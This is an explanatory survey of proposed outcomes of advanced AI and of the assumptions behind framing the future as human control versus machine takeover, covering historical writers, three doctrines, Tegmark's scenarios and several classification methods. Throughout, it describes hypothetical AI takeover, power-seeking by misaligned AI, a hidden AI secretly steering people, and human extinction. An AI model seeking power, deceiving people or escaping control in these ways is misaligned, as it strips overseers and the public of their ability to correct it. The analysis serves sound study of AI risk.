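# Possible outcomes of advanced AI beyond human control or machine takeover, and what they assume

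## What is the idea that either humans or machines must end up in charge?

The two-sided framing is the view that once machines can do more than people can, the only possible outcomes are that humans control advanced AI or that advanced AI controls or destroys humans. Writers have held versions of this view since the 1860s, and many of the researchers and company heads who work on AI today still think in these terms.

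### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as the median human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. They point out that existing models already outperform people in many respects but are not yet general enough to count as AGI. The first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many tasks.

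Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people, including large expert groups, across nearly all tasks. Genewein and colleagues deliberately set this bar high. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go does not qualify, because its skill covers a single domain. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could, in theory, build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. Even a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit what any system can do.

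Other definitions compare the machine with one person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that a superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine that outclasses every individual could still fall short of what a company or a scientific field can do.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match what people want or what is good for them. It is different from control, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI could have aims very close to its makers' and still be impossible to switch off, and an AI with poor aims could still stop every time it is told to.

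Few writers define control, even in long discussions of losing it, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control is about whether people get what they want from the world. Most of the literature uses the word more narrowly, to mean control over the machine. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

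Takeover means an AI or group of AIs seizing power that people cannot take back. Disempowerment is a wider term for people permanently losing the ability to shape their future, whether through takeover or gradually. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose 2024 work Chin and colleagues summarise, described several forms of disempowerment through takeover. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described the gradual route in 2025, in which AI displaces people step by step from the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power.

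A singleton is a world with one decision-making power at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that this power be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a singleton might contain many independent agents with their own goals. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. One way this could happen is for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several powerful AIs or AI-equipped groups persist and none dominates.

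### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius". It appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early newspaper writing. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were busy "creating our own successors". In time, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat people well because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, and he called each side's interests "inseparable" from the other's. Yet he then called for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

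Two years later he published a reply to himself in the same paper. He now described machines as extra human limbs, and called it a mistake to treat them as separate beings and expect them to triumph over mankind. A railway train, he wrote, was a foot that five hundred people could own at once, and every new invention added to the resources of the human body. On this view, humans and machines are not two separate sides. Both pieces are partly jokes (he presents the second as the product of late-night whisky), so they are better evidence of how old the idea is than of whether it is true.

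In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he expected the species to feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, except that machines might do so within a thousand years. In another piece, published only after his death, Turing went further and argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the idea to Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes in a footnote that the machines in the novel never take control.

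The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) contains what may be the plainest early statement of the two outcomes. Good wrote that once people had handed the problems of science over to machines, the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings, a demand that decades later would be called alignment. At about the same time, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disputed in print whether machines could exceed the limits of their makers.

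Six years later, in his better-known paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations of the passage, including Chalmers's, leave out that condition, which makes Good sound more carefree than he was. A discussion published by Gizmodo includes it. Still, Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

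Many people now use a comparison with gorillas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book, humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, while other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on machines in the same way. But humans have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because they make the first move and can choose what to build.

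### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) is a useful guide to the present forms of this framing. The paper sorts public statements by researchers, executives and commentators into three doctrines, labelled dominance, extinction and replacement. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and two at the AI company Conjecture. The sorting is based on their reading of these statements rather than on a poll.

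Believers in dominance expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, a small lead will keep growing and rivals will be unable to catch up. The leader can then use its AI to improve its weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks until it can disarm its opponents with little effort or risk. This assumes that superintelligence is possible and probably near, and that its operators can keep it under control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest example. He wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of mere months could prove decisive. Some who hold this view hope to avoid a disarming strike by having a coalition of democracies pull ahead and then offer its rivals a deal.

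The extinction doctrine shares nearly all of this, including the pace, but differs on control. Its adherents think that developers will build superintelligence before anyone has solved the alignment problem, that nobody could then restrain it, and that the loss of control would be permanent. Most goals such a system might have would require energy, materials and computing power, which it would eventually divert from human use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest example of an adherent. Amadori and colleagues also cite the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The label is a little narrow, since they include the collapse of civilisation and permanent subjugation in the same doctrine. They also count a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which called for making the risk of extinction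 from AI a global priority. Somebody could sign that statement while thinking extinction unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how many people hold the doctrine.

These two camps differ only in whether they assume control techniques will be ready in time. Amadori and colleagues add that virtually everyone who considers superintelligence feasible in the near term agrees that an unaligned one would be uncontrollable. No survey supports that claim, so it is best read as an impression of what prominent people in the debate think.

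People in the replacement camp doubt that humans and machines will compete for control. They expect AI to take over some or most human work, doing it faster and more cheaply, while separate states and a recognisable economy continue. They don't expect any country to conquer the rest through AI, or humans to go extinct. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is a clear example, and the investor Marc Andreessen also belongs to this camp. Most of them expect slower progress than the other camps do, often because they think AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. They disagree about nearly everything else, including whether jobs will disappear and whether the change will be good. In the most extreme version of this view, humans remain in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers, so they would be in charge only in an unusual sense.

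Many people do not fit neatly into a single doctrine. The shorter version of *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, names only Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and LeCun as relatively clean cases. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. He is cited on the need for democracies to stay ahead of China, on a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (a figure that includes deliberate misuse), and as the author of an optimistic essay in which AI speeds up science without overturning the political order. These positions are compatible if read as a range of possibilities. The doctrines are therefore more useful for classifying predictions than for classifying people.

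Dominance and extinction match the two outcomes in the older texts, in which either humans or machines end up in charge. But Turing and Good had humanity as the side that might keep control, while in the dominance doctrine that side is one state or company, and everyone else loses whether or not the machine obeys.

### Four assumptions

The two-sided framing rests on four claims that a person could accept or reject separately.

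This idea assumes that machines will surpass humans. That can mean that they far surpass any individual at every intellectual activity, as in Good's definition, or that they outperform whole organisations of experts at nearly everything, as in the DeepMind report. Both readings assume that the abilities of people and machines can be compared on something like a common scale, as Chalmers openly does for the sake of his argument. Both also concern only capability, so a machine could surpass people in either sense without holding power over anyone.

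The idea that either humans or machines must end up in charge also assumes that each group is a single actor with one set of interests, so that a gain for any machine counts as a gain for the machine side. Either half of this assumption could be false on its own, since humans might be united while AIs were not, or the reverse. The number of machines does not determine whether they form one side. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. The idea requires these copies, and any rival systems, to behave as one side.

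The framing also treats control as all or nothing, and assumes that machines gain whatever control people lose. Chin and colleagues describe control as coming in degrees and at different levels, so someone can lose control over a detail but keep it over the larger aim. In their account, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if the food supply were badly disrupted. The all-or-nothing framing leaves out such cases, as well as those in which people and machines share power.

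The final assumption is that the stronger party will use its strength against the weaker, though not necessarily out of malice. People endanger gorillas mostly because they want the land gorillas live on, and in the extinction doctrine machines endanger people in the same way, except that they want the land for data centres instead of farms. The assumption also applies when humans are in charge and use their power to keep machines subservient, by means of Turing's power switch. It is separate from the claim that machines will surpass their makers. In his first letter, Butler had no doubt that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, but he still expected them to be kind.

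## What other outcomes have been proposed?

Many writers consider two outcomes too few and have proposed lists of four to more than seventy. Some describe imagined futures one by one, some branch on a series of yes-or-no questions, and others choose several features of the future and combine the values each could take. A list made with one method can easily leave out an outcome that another method would include.

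### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known list is in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve scenarios for the next ten thousand years. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. He claimed that the list spanned the range of possibilities, but not that it was complete. In these scenarios, a cyborg is a person with built-in machine parts, and an upload is a person's mind running on a computer. Conn (2017) summarised the scenarios for the institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, roughly as follows.

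- Libertarian utopia: people, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live side by side in peace because all of them respect property rights.
- Benevolent dictator: an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people are glad of it.
- Egalitarian utopia: people, cyborgs and uploads live in peace on a guaranteed income, without private property.
- Gatekeeper: a superintelligence stops anyone from building another one and otherwise interferes as little as it can.
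- Protector god: a hidden AI makes people as happy as possible while letting them feel that they steer their own fate.
- Enslaved god: people keep a superintelligence confined and use the technology and wealth it produces, for good or ill.
- Conquerors: an AI takes control and gets rid of people, whom it regards as dangerous, annoying or wasteful.
- Descendants: AIs gently replace people, who come to see them as worthy heirs.
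- Zookeeper: an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, and they are miserable.
- 1984: a human surveillance state permanently bans the research that could lead to superintelligence.
- Reversion: people give up advanced technology and live much as the Amish do.
- Self-destruction: people wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

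In the book, Tegmark imagines these worlds in detail and looks for reasons they might never happen or not last. In the libertarian utopia, Earth has zones for machines, zones for people and mixed zones. The superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, and nobody else can challenge their power. Land is the only thing people own that the machines want to buy, so many people in the mixed zones live well by selling a little of it for a permanent income.

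Tegmark then asks why the AIs should keep respecting the property of people they do not need, and why the smartest AI should not take over from the rest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect people for having created them. Tegmark replies that people feel no such gratitude to their own DNA, and use birth control even though it keeps that DNA from being passed on. Even AIs that followed the rules could persuade people to sell the rest of their land, and falling birth rates could end the human species within a few thousand years.

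Stories are good for showing how one outcome can turn into another, as when peaceful coexistence ends in extinction. But someone has to think of each story, and the method offers no way to tell which ones are missing. For example, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 has no entry of its own among the twelve scenarios.

The institute also ran an online survey to accompany the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. The egalitarian utopia was the favourite, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*. Respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably come across the book or the institute first, so the result cannot be taken to represent public opinion. The scenarios' names probably affected it too, since few people would pick a "dictator" or a "zookeeper" over a "utopia". It is also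 unclear why people chose the egalitarian utopia. Nobody has built a superintelligence in that scenario, but the institute's one-line summary, which the survey page recommended for quick descriptions, does not mention this, so someone could have chosen it for the guaranteed income alone.

A national sample is better evidence of what the public thinks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it published these figures. They concern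 whether and how to build superintelligence, so they do not show which of the twelve worlds Americans would prefer.

### Longer lists and their limits

The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* takes the same approach much further. It began as a brainstorm, partly inspired by Tegmark's scenarios, and has grown to 73 entries in eight groups, with the help of readers' suggestions. In 22 entries nobody builds AGI, for instance because governments agree to limit computing power, or because economists find a way to tax catastrophic risk so heavily that the work no longer pays. People build AGI and die in eight entries, and survive it in the other 43. Some of these 43 have no counterpart in Tegmark's list. In one, the AI finds that it can pursue its goals more easily in a distant galaxy and leaves. In another, machine intelligence stops improving at about the level of a very clever person. In a third,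 many AIs compete, only some of them care about people, and humanity survives for as long as the caring ones are strong enough.

These proportions are not evidence about what will happen. A suggestion needed only a 0.01 per cent chance, in the author's own estimate, to be included. If all 73 entries had exactly that chance, they would add up to less than one per cent. Some entries also overlap. Two describe an AI that turns people into paperclips and differ only in whether the AI is conscious. Others are not really outcomes. A machine that truthfully answers questions is a type of AI, and a terrorist campaign against AI developers is an event. Either could lead to very different worlds.

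One reader objected that the real future might be a mixture of many entries on the list, and gave an example. In it, AI develops alongside human enhancement, with political struggles, economic disruption and several close calls. Some people end up enhanced, some simulated, some left behind and some idle in paradise. A list of separate stories doesn't describe such a world well, because each story tends to give everyone the same fate.

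Shorter lists tend to address narrower questions. For example, Koichi Takahashi's four scenarios cover whether one AI or many would dominate, and Chalmers's four options cover what could happen to people in a world of superintelligent machines.

### Good outcomes and the conditions they need

Another forum post, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, covers only outcomes that someone has proposed as good. It sorts them into five clusters and describes what would have to be true for each to work. The clusters are meant as ingredients, so one future could combine several.

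| Vision | What happens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage first. People and groups care more about how much they have than about having more than others. Defence is cheaper than attack. The new bargaining tools work. |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and nobody may impose one on the rest | People can really leave a group, even when others are far more capable than they are. Everyone accepts the basic rules. |
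| Waypoint futures | Humanity puts off permanent choices and keeps its options open while it learns more | What people learn is worth the delay. The institutions that keep options open do not become permanent themselves. AI can safely help with moral questions and forecasting. |
| Cosmic bargains | People accept a limited share of the universe from their AI successors in return for survival | The AIs have some reason to offer a deal. The share is large enough for people to flourish. Something keeps the deal in force. |
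| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they had thought about it properly, and brings that about | AI can do this without distorting people's wishes or adding its own. The wishes agree, or people can settle their differences by compromise. |

Once a vision's conditions are written out, critics can identify where it fails. In liberal pluralism, the right to leave means little unless some authority can overrule anyone who tries to keep people in, and nobody can leave that authority's reach. A world with many ways of life might therefore need a single power at the top, which could make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Cosmic bargains require people to understand an AI's mind well enough to know that it would keep its word, but if they could do that, they could probably have built an aligned AI in the first place.

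The post criticizes most of these visions for describing a stable world but skipping the dangerous transition to it, when AI is improving quickly and nobody has yet built the institutions the visions rely on. Countries that expect enormous wealth in twenty years might still fight over who will be in the best position when it comes. This gap is serious because people can influence the transition more directly than they can influence the world that follows.

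Which vision people prefer also depends heavily on what they fear, so two people who agree about what a good life is can still want different futures. Someone who worries most about extreme misuse of AI will accept a greater concentration of power, while someone who worries about making permanent mistakes will want power spread out, even if that brings some disorder.

### Branching on yes-or-no questions

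A tree of yes-or-no questions is supposed to leave no gaps, since each question has one answer or the other for every possible world. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, also a forum post, is a clear example of such a tree. Its author once believed that people would either align AGI and live happily ever after or fail and all die. The author dropped this view after realising that people might never build AGI, and that a single yes-or-no answer usually cannot describe the future.

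The tree uses eleven questions instead. They include whether a major catastrophe occurs, whether anyone builds a superintelligence, whether AI takes over and whether people are better off than in 2025. Eleven independent yes-or-no questions would give 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. The tree has only twelve endgames because many questions arise only after certain answers. For example, the question of whether an AI killed everyone after its takeover arises only if there was a takeover.

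The author ranks the endgames from best to worst. The best is a world where AI serves society as a whole and also respects animals and any conscious machines. A world where many groups have their own superintelligence is second, and one where nobody builds it is third. The next three are AI that serves only humans, AI that serves its creators, and misaligned AI that for some reason does not take over. A takeover that happens to be good for people is seventh, ahead of AI tyranny, major catastrophe and the death of everyone. In the last two, people survive but would rather be dead, either as a side effect of the AI's goals or because the AI is deliberately maximising their suffering. The ranking is personal, but it places a good takeover above a human-made catastrophe, which someone who cared only about who was in control would probably not do.

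The tree's questions rely on sharp thresholds, which produce some odd results. "Kill everyone" means that the population falls by more than 99.9 per cent within a hundred years of a takeover, so nearly eight million of today's roughly eight billion people could survive and the outcome would still count as everyone dying. AI counts as centralised if ten companies control it, but not if eleven do. The author concedes that many worlds will be ambiguous, and that in a multipolar world several endgames might exist at once in different places, which a single path through a tree cannot show.

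*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the bad outcomes more finely, into recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. It does not count a small surviving population as extinction. It also requires evidence that a loss is permanent, in addition to evidence that the harm is severe. By that standard, the major catastrophe in *Ranking the endgames of AI development* need not be an ending, because it means only that technology has not recovered a hundred years later. One reader pointed out that a society might recover and then move on to one of the other endgames.

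In 2023, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa published a flowchart in which seven questions lead to five possible worlds. The first four are whether superintelligence is feasible, and whether people can stop the race to build it, keep it under control, and manage all the other risks to humanity. The last three concern the AI's ethics. He assumes that a society of superintelligent machines could eventually maintain itself without human help.

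In Yamakawa's flowchart, if people stop the race or keep control, the world either stays more or less as it is now or suffers a disaster with some other cause. If they lose control to an AI that does not care about life on Earth, the result is also disaster. An AI that does care might protect life indefinitely, like Tegmark's protector god. But it might also conclude that living things inevitably suffer and that the kindest course is to let them die out painlessly by preventing births. The AI would then either survive to keep suffering low or end its own existence too. Few other lists include an AI that ends humanity out of compassion. Yamakawa found this outcome by first assuming that the AI was benevolent and then asking what benevolence would mean.

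Branching can hide differences between outcomes and leave some outcomes out. The same flowchart uses one label for both a world in which people control a superintelligence and a world without one, although life in the two would be very different. Yamakawa also discusses mutualism, a relationship that benefits both parties, and thinks AI may need people for decades to run chip factories and obtain materials. But he considers this under the question of whether people can keep control, so he treats it as a way to prolong human control and doesn't list partnership as an outcome.

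Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, include cases that these trees miss. They consider only futures in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and classify them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. In the first three cases, the AI might be doing exactly what its users want. People would then be using their control over AI to cause human extinction, a possibility that the two-sided framing leaves out. Trees can also be used to estimate the chances of different outcomes, as the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have done.

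### Combining several dimensions

The third method starts with features of the future and writes the stories last. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses general morphological analysis, a technique Fritz Zwicky devised for problems with many parts that are hard to quantify. The paper describes the future along 14 dimensions, such as when advanced AI arrives, how suddenly it improves and how widely it spreads. Four dimensions have four possible values each and ten have three, so taking one value from every dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, possible futures.

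Fifteen million futures are too many to examine, so the researchers narrowed them down. They asked people with knowledge of AI or AI risk to rate the likelihood and impact of each value, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. They then paired the values, discarded redundant and inconsistent pairs to leave 1,120, and averaged the ratings within each remaining pair. The k-means algorithm, which groups points that lie close together, sorted the pairs into four clusters, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each cluster.

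In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than forty years to arrive. In *Accelerating Change*, large technology companies gain power at the expense of states. In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general intelligence emerges from many modest AI systems that communicate with one another. *Emergence*, in which a secretive programme in an arms race makes a sudden leap within twenty years, is closest to the classic story of sudden takeover. Participants rated *Emergence* the least likely of the four and the most damaging. They gave these ratings in 2022, when they thought general AI would most likely arrive in 20 to 40 years.

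This method is useful because it forces people to consider combinations they would not have thought of. *Accelerating Change*, for instance, combines fierce competition with fairly good safety standards, which few storytellers would put together. But the participants' likelihood ratings are less informative than they seem, because they are not probabilities in the ordinary sense. Participants rated the likelihood of general AI arriving in under 20 years at 42 per cent, in 20 to 40 years at 66 per cent and in more than 40 years at 43 per cent. These add up to 151 per cent, although only one of the three can happen.

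Averaging makes this worse. For example, Kilian and colleagues combine human-level general AI, rated at 0.51, with a competitive race to develop it, rated at 0.55, and get 0.53. But the probability of both can't be higher than that of the less likely one, 0.51, and would be about 0.28 if they were independent. The clusters also group pairs with similar ratings, which need not describe similar worlds, and the researchers choose the number of clusters. The four futures are therefore more like a summary of expert opinion in 2022 than a reduction of the fifteen million.

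The study is also limited by its choice of dimensions. Because it was about security, all fourteen concern the technology, its developers, its risks and its governance. None covers whether people merge with machines, whether AIs treat people kindly or whether anyone is happy, so no combination of values could produce Tegmark's "descendants" or "benevolent dictator" scenarios.

### Sorting Tegmark's twelve scenarios

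The same method works well on a smaller scale for Tegmark's list. The table below classifies each outcome by whether superintelligence exists, who makes the major decisions and how people fare. The last column compares the result with the two-sided framing.

| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Who makes the large decisions? | How do people fare? | Place in the two-sided framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
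| Enslaved god | Yes | The people who confine it | Depends on those people | Human control |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | They die | Machine control |
| Zookeeper | Yes | AI | Badly | Machine control |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | AI | Very well, but with no say in the future | Machine control |
| Protector god | Yes | AI, in secret | Well, and they feel free | Machine control |
| Descendants | Yes | AI, increasingly | Contentedly, until none are left | Machine control, with consent |
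| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Mostly AIs; people in their own zones | Many well, some very badly | Machine control, with limits |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | People, except on building superintelligence | Much as they arrange it, with limited technology | Neither |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People, cyborgs and uploads | Well | Neither |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | Safe from AI but not free | Neither |
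| Reversion | No | People | With few modern comforts | Neither |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | They die | Neither |

Four of the scenarios fall outside the framing because nobody builds a superintelligence. They challenge the assumption that machines will surpass people, but they do not describe what would happen if machines did. They also differ widely from one another. In *1984*, a few people hold all the power, so the absence of a machine ruler does not make the rest free.

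Seven of the eight scenarios with a superintelligence are versions of human or machine control. The libertarian utopia is the hardest to classify. People govern their own zones and have legal rights, so it could count as shared power, but they keep those rights only as long as far stronger AIs choose to respect them. The table therefore puts it under machine control. The descendants scenario raises a different doubt because people in it approve of being replaced, but it still ends with nobody left to shape a human future.

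In the half where machines are in control, people can be dead, caged, pampered or contentedly unaware that an AI is in charge. We therefore can't infer much about what life would be like from who makes the decisions. Globaia's *How It Could Go* also separates these two questions, plotting 34 futures with human control on one axis and human wellbeing on the other. According to the page, most of its futures involve surrendering control. As with the 73 forum entries, this reflects which futures people have described, not how likely they are.

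A summary of the book from the consultancy Innovation Vista groups the scenarios differently, into those where superintelligence and people coexist, those where something prevents superintelligence, and those where people go extinct. It places the zookeeper with the benevolent dictator, as a friendly AI that wants to live with people, although the zookeeper's captives are miserable. It places the gatekeeper with *1984* and reversion because the gatekeeper prevents superintelligence, although it is itself a superintelligence.

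The gatekeeper is also the only scenario with a superintelligence that fits neither half of the two-sided framing. It decides one matter and leaves the rest to people. Whether that is machine control depends on what control means. A gatekeeper strong enough to stop every rival project on Earth would probably count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, however rarely it acted. But if control means making the decisions, people still make nearly all of them.

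## Is the choice between human control and machine control too narrow?

The gatekeeper is only one difficulty for the two-sided framing. Critics have made several complaints about the framing, which need separate answers because some could be right while others are wrong.

### Four complaints

The easiest complaint to prove is that the list of options is incomplete, because one counterexample is enough, such as a world where nobody ever builds a superintelligence. That is a weak objection, though, since an incomplete list can still include every outcome that is at all likely.

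A more serious complaint is that people and machines can share control. The forum post *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes a continuum of possible AIs. One extreme is a servant that does whatever wins immediate approval. A "parent AI" further along cares about a person's opinion but will overrule it for the person's long-term good. The other extreme is an AI that could manage without ever meeting a human. It is hard to say where human control stops on this continuum.

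Control also has more than one part. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comments, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and points out that people can do one without the other. Ministers might sign every order themselves but rely completely on an AI's advice about what to sign. Or they might let an AI run the power grid while distrusting it, watching it closely and keeping the means to take over.

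Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that control is not zero-sum, though she does not develop the point. This is true if control means the ability to set goals and achieve them, as it does for Chin and colleagues. A new vaccine, for example, gives people more control over their lives without taking any from the AI that designed it. But the final say in a dispute is zero-sum, because only one party can have it. Much of the disagreement about the framing comes from people meaning different things by "control".

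Another objection is that neither humanity nor AI is a single party. The first AGI would deal with particular laboratories, companies and governments, each with its own aims, and some of them might side with it against the others. Such divisions could exist even if control could not be shared, but they make sharing more likely because alliances can then include both people and machines.

The last complaint is that the interests of people and machines need not conflict. They need not coincide either, as the blog post *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* illustrates with medieval lords, who probably never thought their serfs loved them. The lords calculated, correctly, that the serfs would keep working as long as the lords kept their side of the bargain. (In this comparison people are the lords and the AIs are the serfs.)

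If control can be shared, human control and machine control are not the only options. Compatible interests do not show this, because they affect how well the weaker side lives rather than who makes the decisions. Tegmark's benevolent dictator, for example, has no conflict with its subjects but still rules them. This distinction matters because the most detailed argument against the two-option framing is mainly about interests.

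### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AIs much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reasons to seek power over them if the AIs' objectives were wrong. Power is useful for most goals, including harmless ones. Brennan-Marquez's *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in the 2023 *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, grants that such an AGI might exist but argues that once it had power, it would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

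The essay is partly a reply to a parable in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. Bostrom does not say how the story ends, but the reader is supposed to fear for the sparrows. Brennan-Marquez thinks other animals make equally good comparisons, and uses them to describe three stable relationships, or equilibria, in which neither side wipes out or subjugates the other.

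One of these equilibria is mutualism. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. Mutualism can also survive a huge difference in power. Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Bee Intelligentsia" in 10,000 BC, writing worried papers about humans' growing abilities. The bees would be right that humans could destroy them, but if they understood pollination they could also predict that humans would one day want to protect them.

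An AGI might likewise find people useful, or spare them because they might become useful later. He admits that this could look like domestication, but he doesn't think domestication has to be a catastrophe, and gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food.

In conflict avoidance, the parties are a threat to each other but find it easier to keep apart than to fight. People could probably come close to eradicating jellyfish if they made it a priority, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Rival companies and criminal gangs also tend to look for new markets or divide up existing ones rather than fight to the end, because even a much weaker opponent can do a lot of damage when desperate. An AGI that needed energy might therefore invent a better way of collecting it, or share the existing supply to avoid a long conflict. This equilibrium can still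 be violent, as when people kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes without endangering mosquitoes as a group.

The third equilibrium is indifference, which is how people treat plankton and most other life in the sea. Brennan-Marquez thinks this may be the best comparison if AGI becomes vastly more capable than people. Whether indifference would be safe for people depends on what the AGI wants. They might never notice an AGI that devoted itself to mastering Go or making art for its own enjoyment, but one that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would destroy them without any hostility.

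The essay then argues that catastrophes are a small share of all relationships between species and between groups of people. It concludes that unless someone can show why AGI would be different, the best assumption is that it will follow the same pattern.

An AGI, however, could be far more capable than any animal. Brennan-Marquez replies that greater capability would make it easier to attack humans but also easier to avoid them, so we cannot tell from capability which an AGI would choose. Suppose that people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. They might use it to eradicate jellyfish, but if it also let a diver kill the odd jellyfish that came too close, few people would bother to eradicate them all.

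He thinks greater capability would help cooperation most of all, because species have usually failed to cooperate when they could not talk to each other. He borrows an example from another of Katja Grace's essays, on why people do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful work in tiny spaces, and people might gladly pay them for it, but nobody can explain the job to an ant. An AGI could explain itself to people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it might build a fleet of robots to search the world, or hire people to look.

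### Counting species

The argument from frequency depends on which relationships are counted. Most pairs of species hardly interact, and sea species are so numerous that they dominate the total. People leave plankton alone largely because they have no other use for most of the open ocean. They have been equally indifferent to many rainforest species, which have suffered badly because people wanted the land. Brennan-Marquez mentions the rainforest himself and calls this kind of harm incidental. He is right about the motive, but that does not make the harm rarer or less severe.

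A hypothetical example shows how much competition matters. Suppose that people compete seriously with 2 per cent of other species and ruin half of those. They would then ruin only 1 per cent of all species, but a species living on land that people wanted would have a one in two chance of being ruined. Humans live on the planet where any AGI would start out, and use land, electricity and metals that it might want. Whether it would compete with people for them is uncertain, but we can infer very little about this from how often people live peacefully with species they don't compete with, such as plankton.

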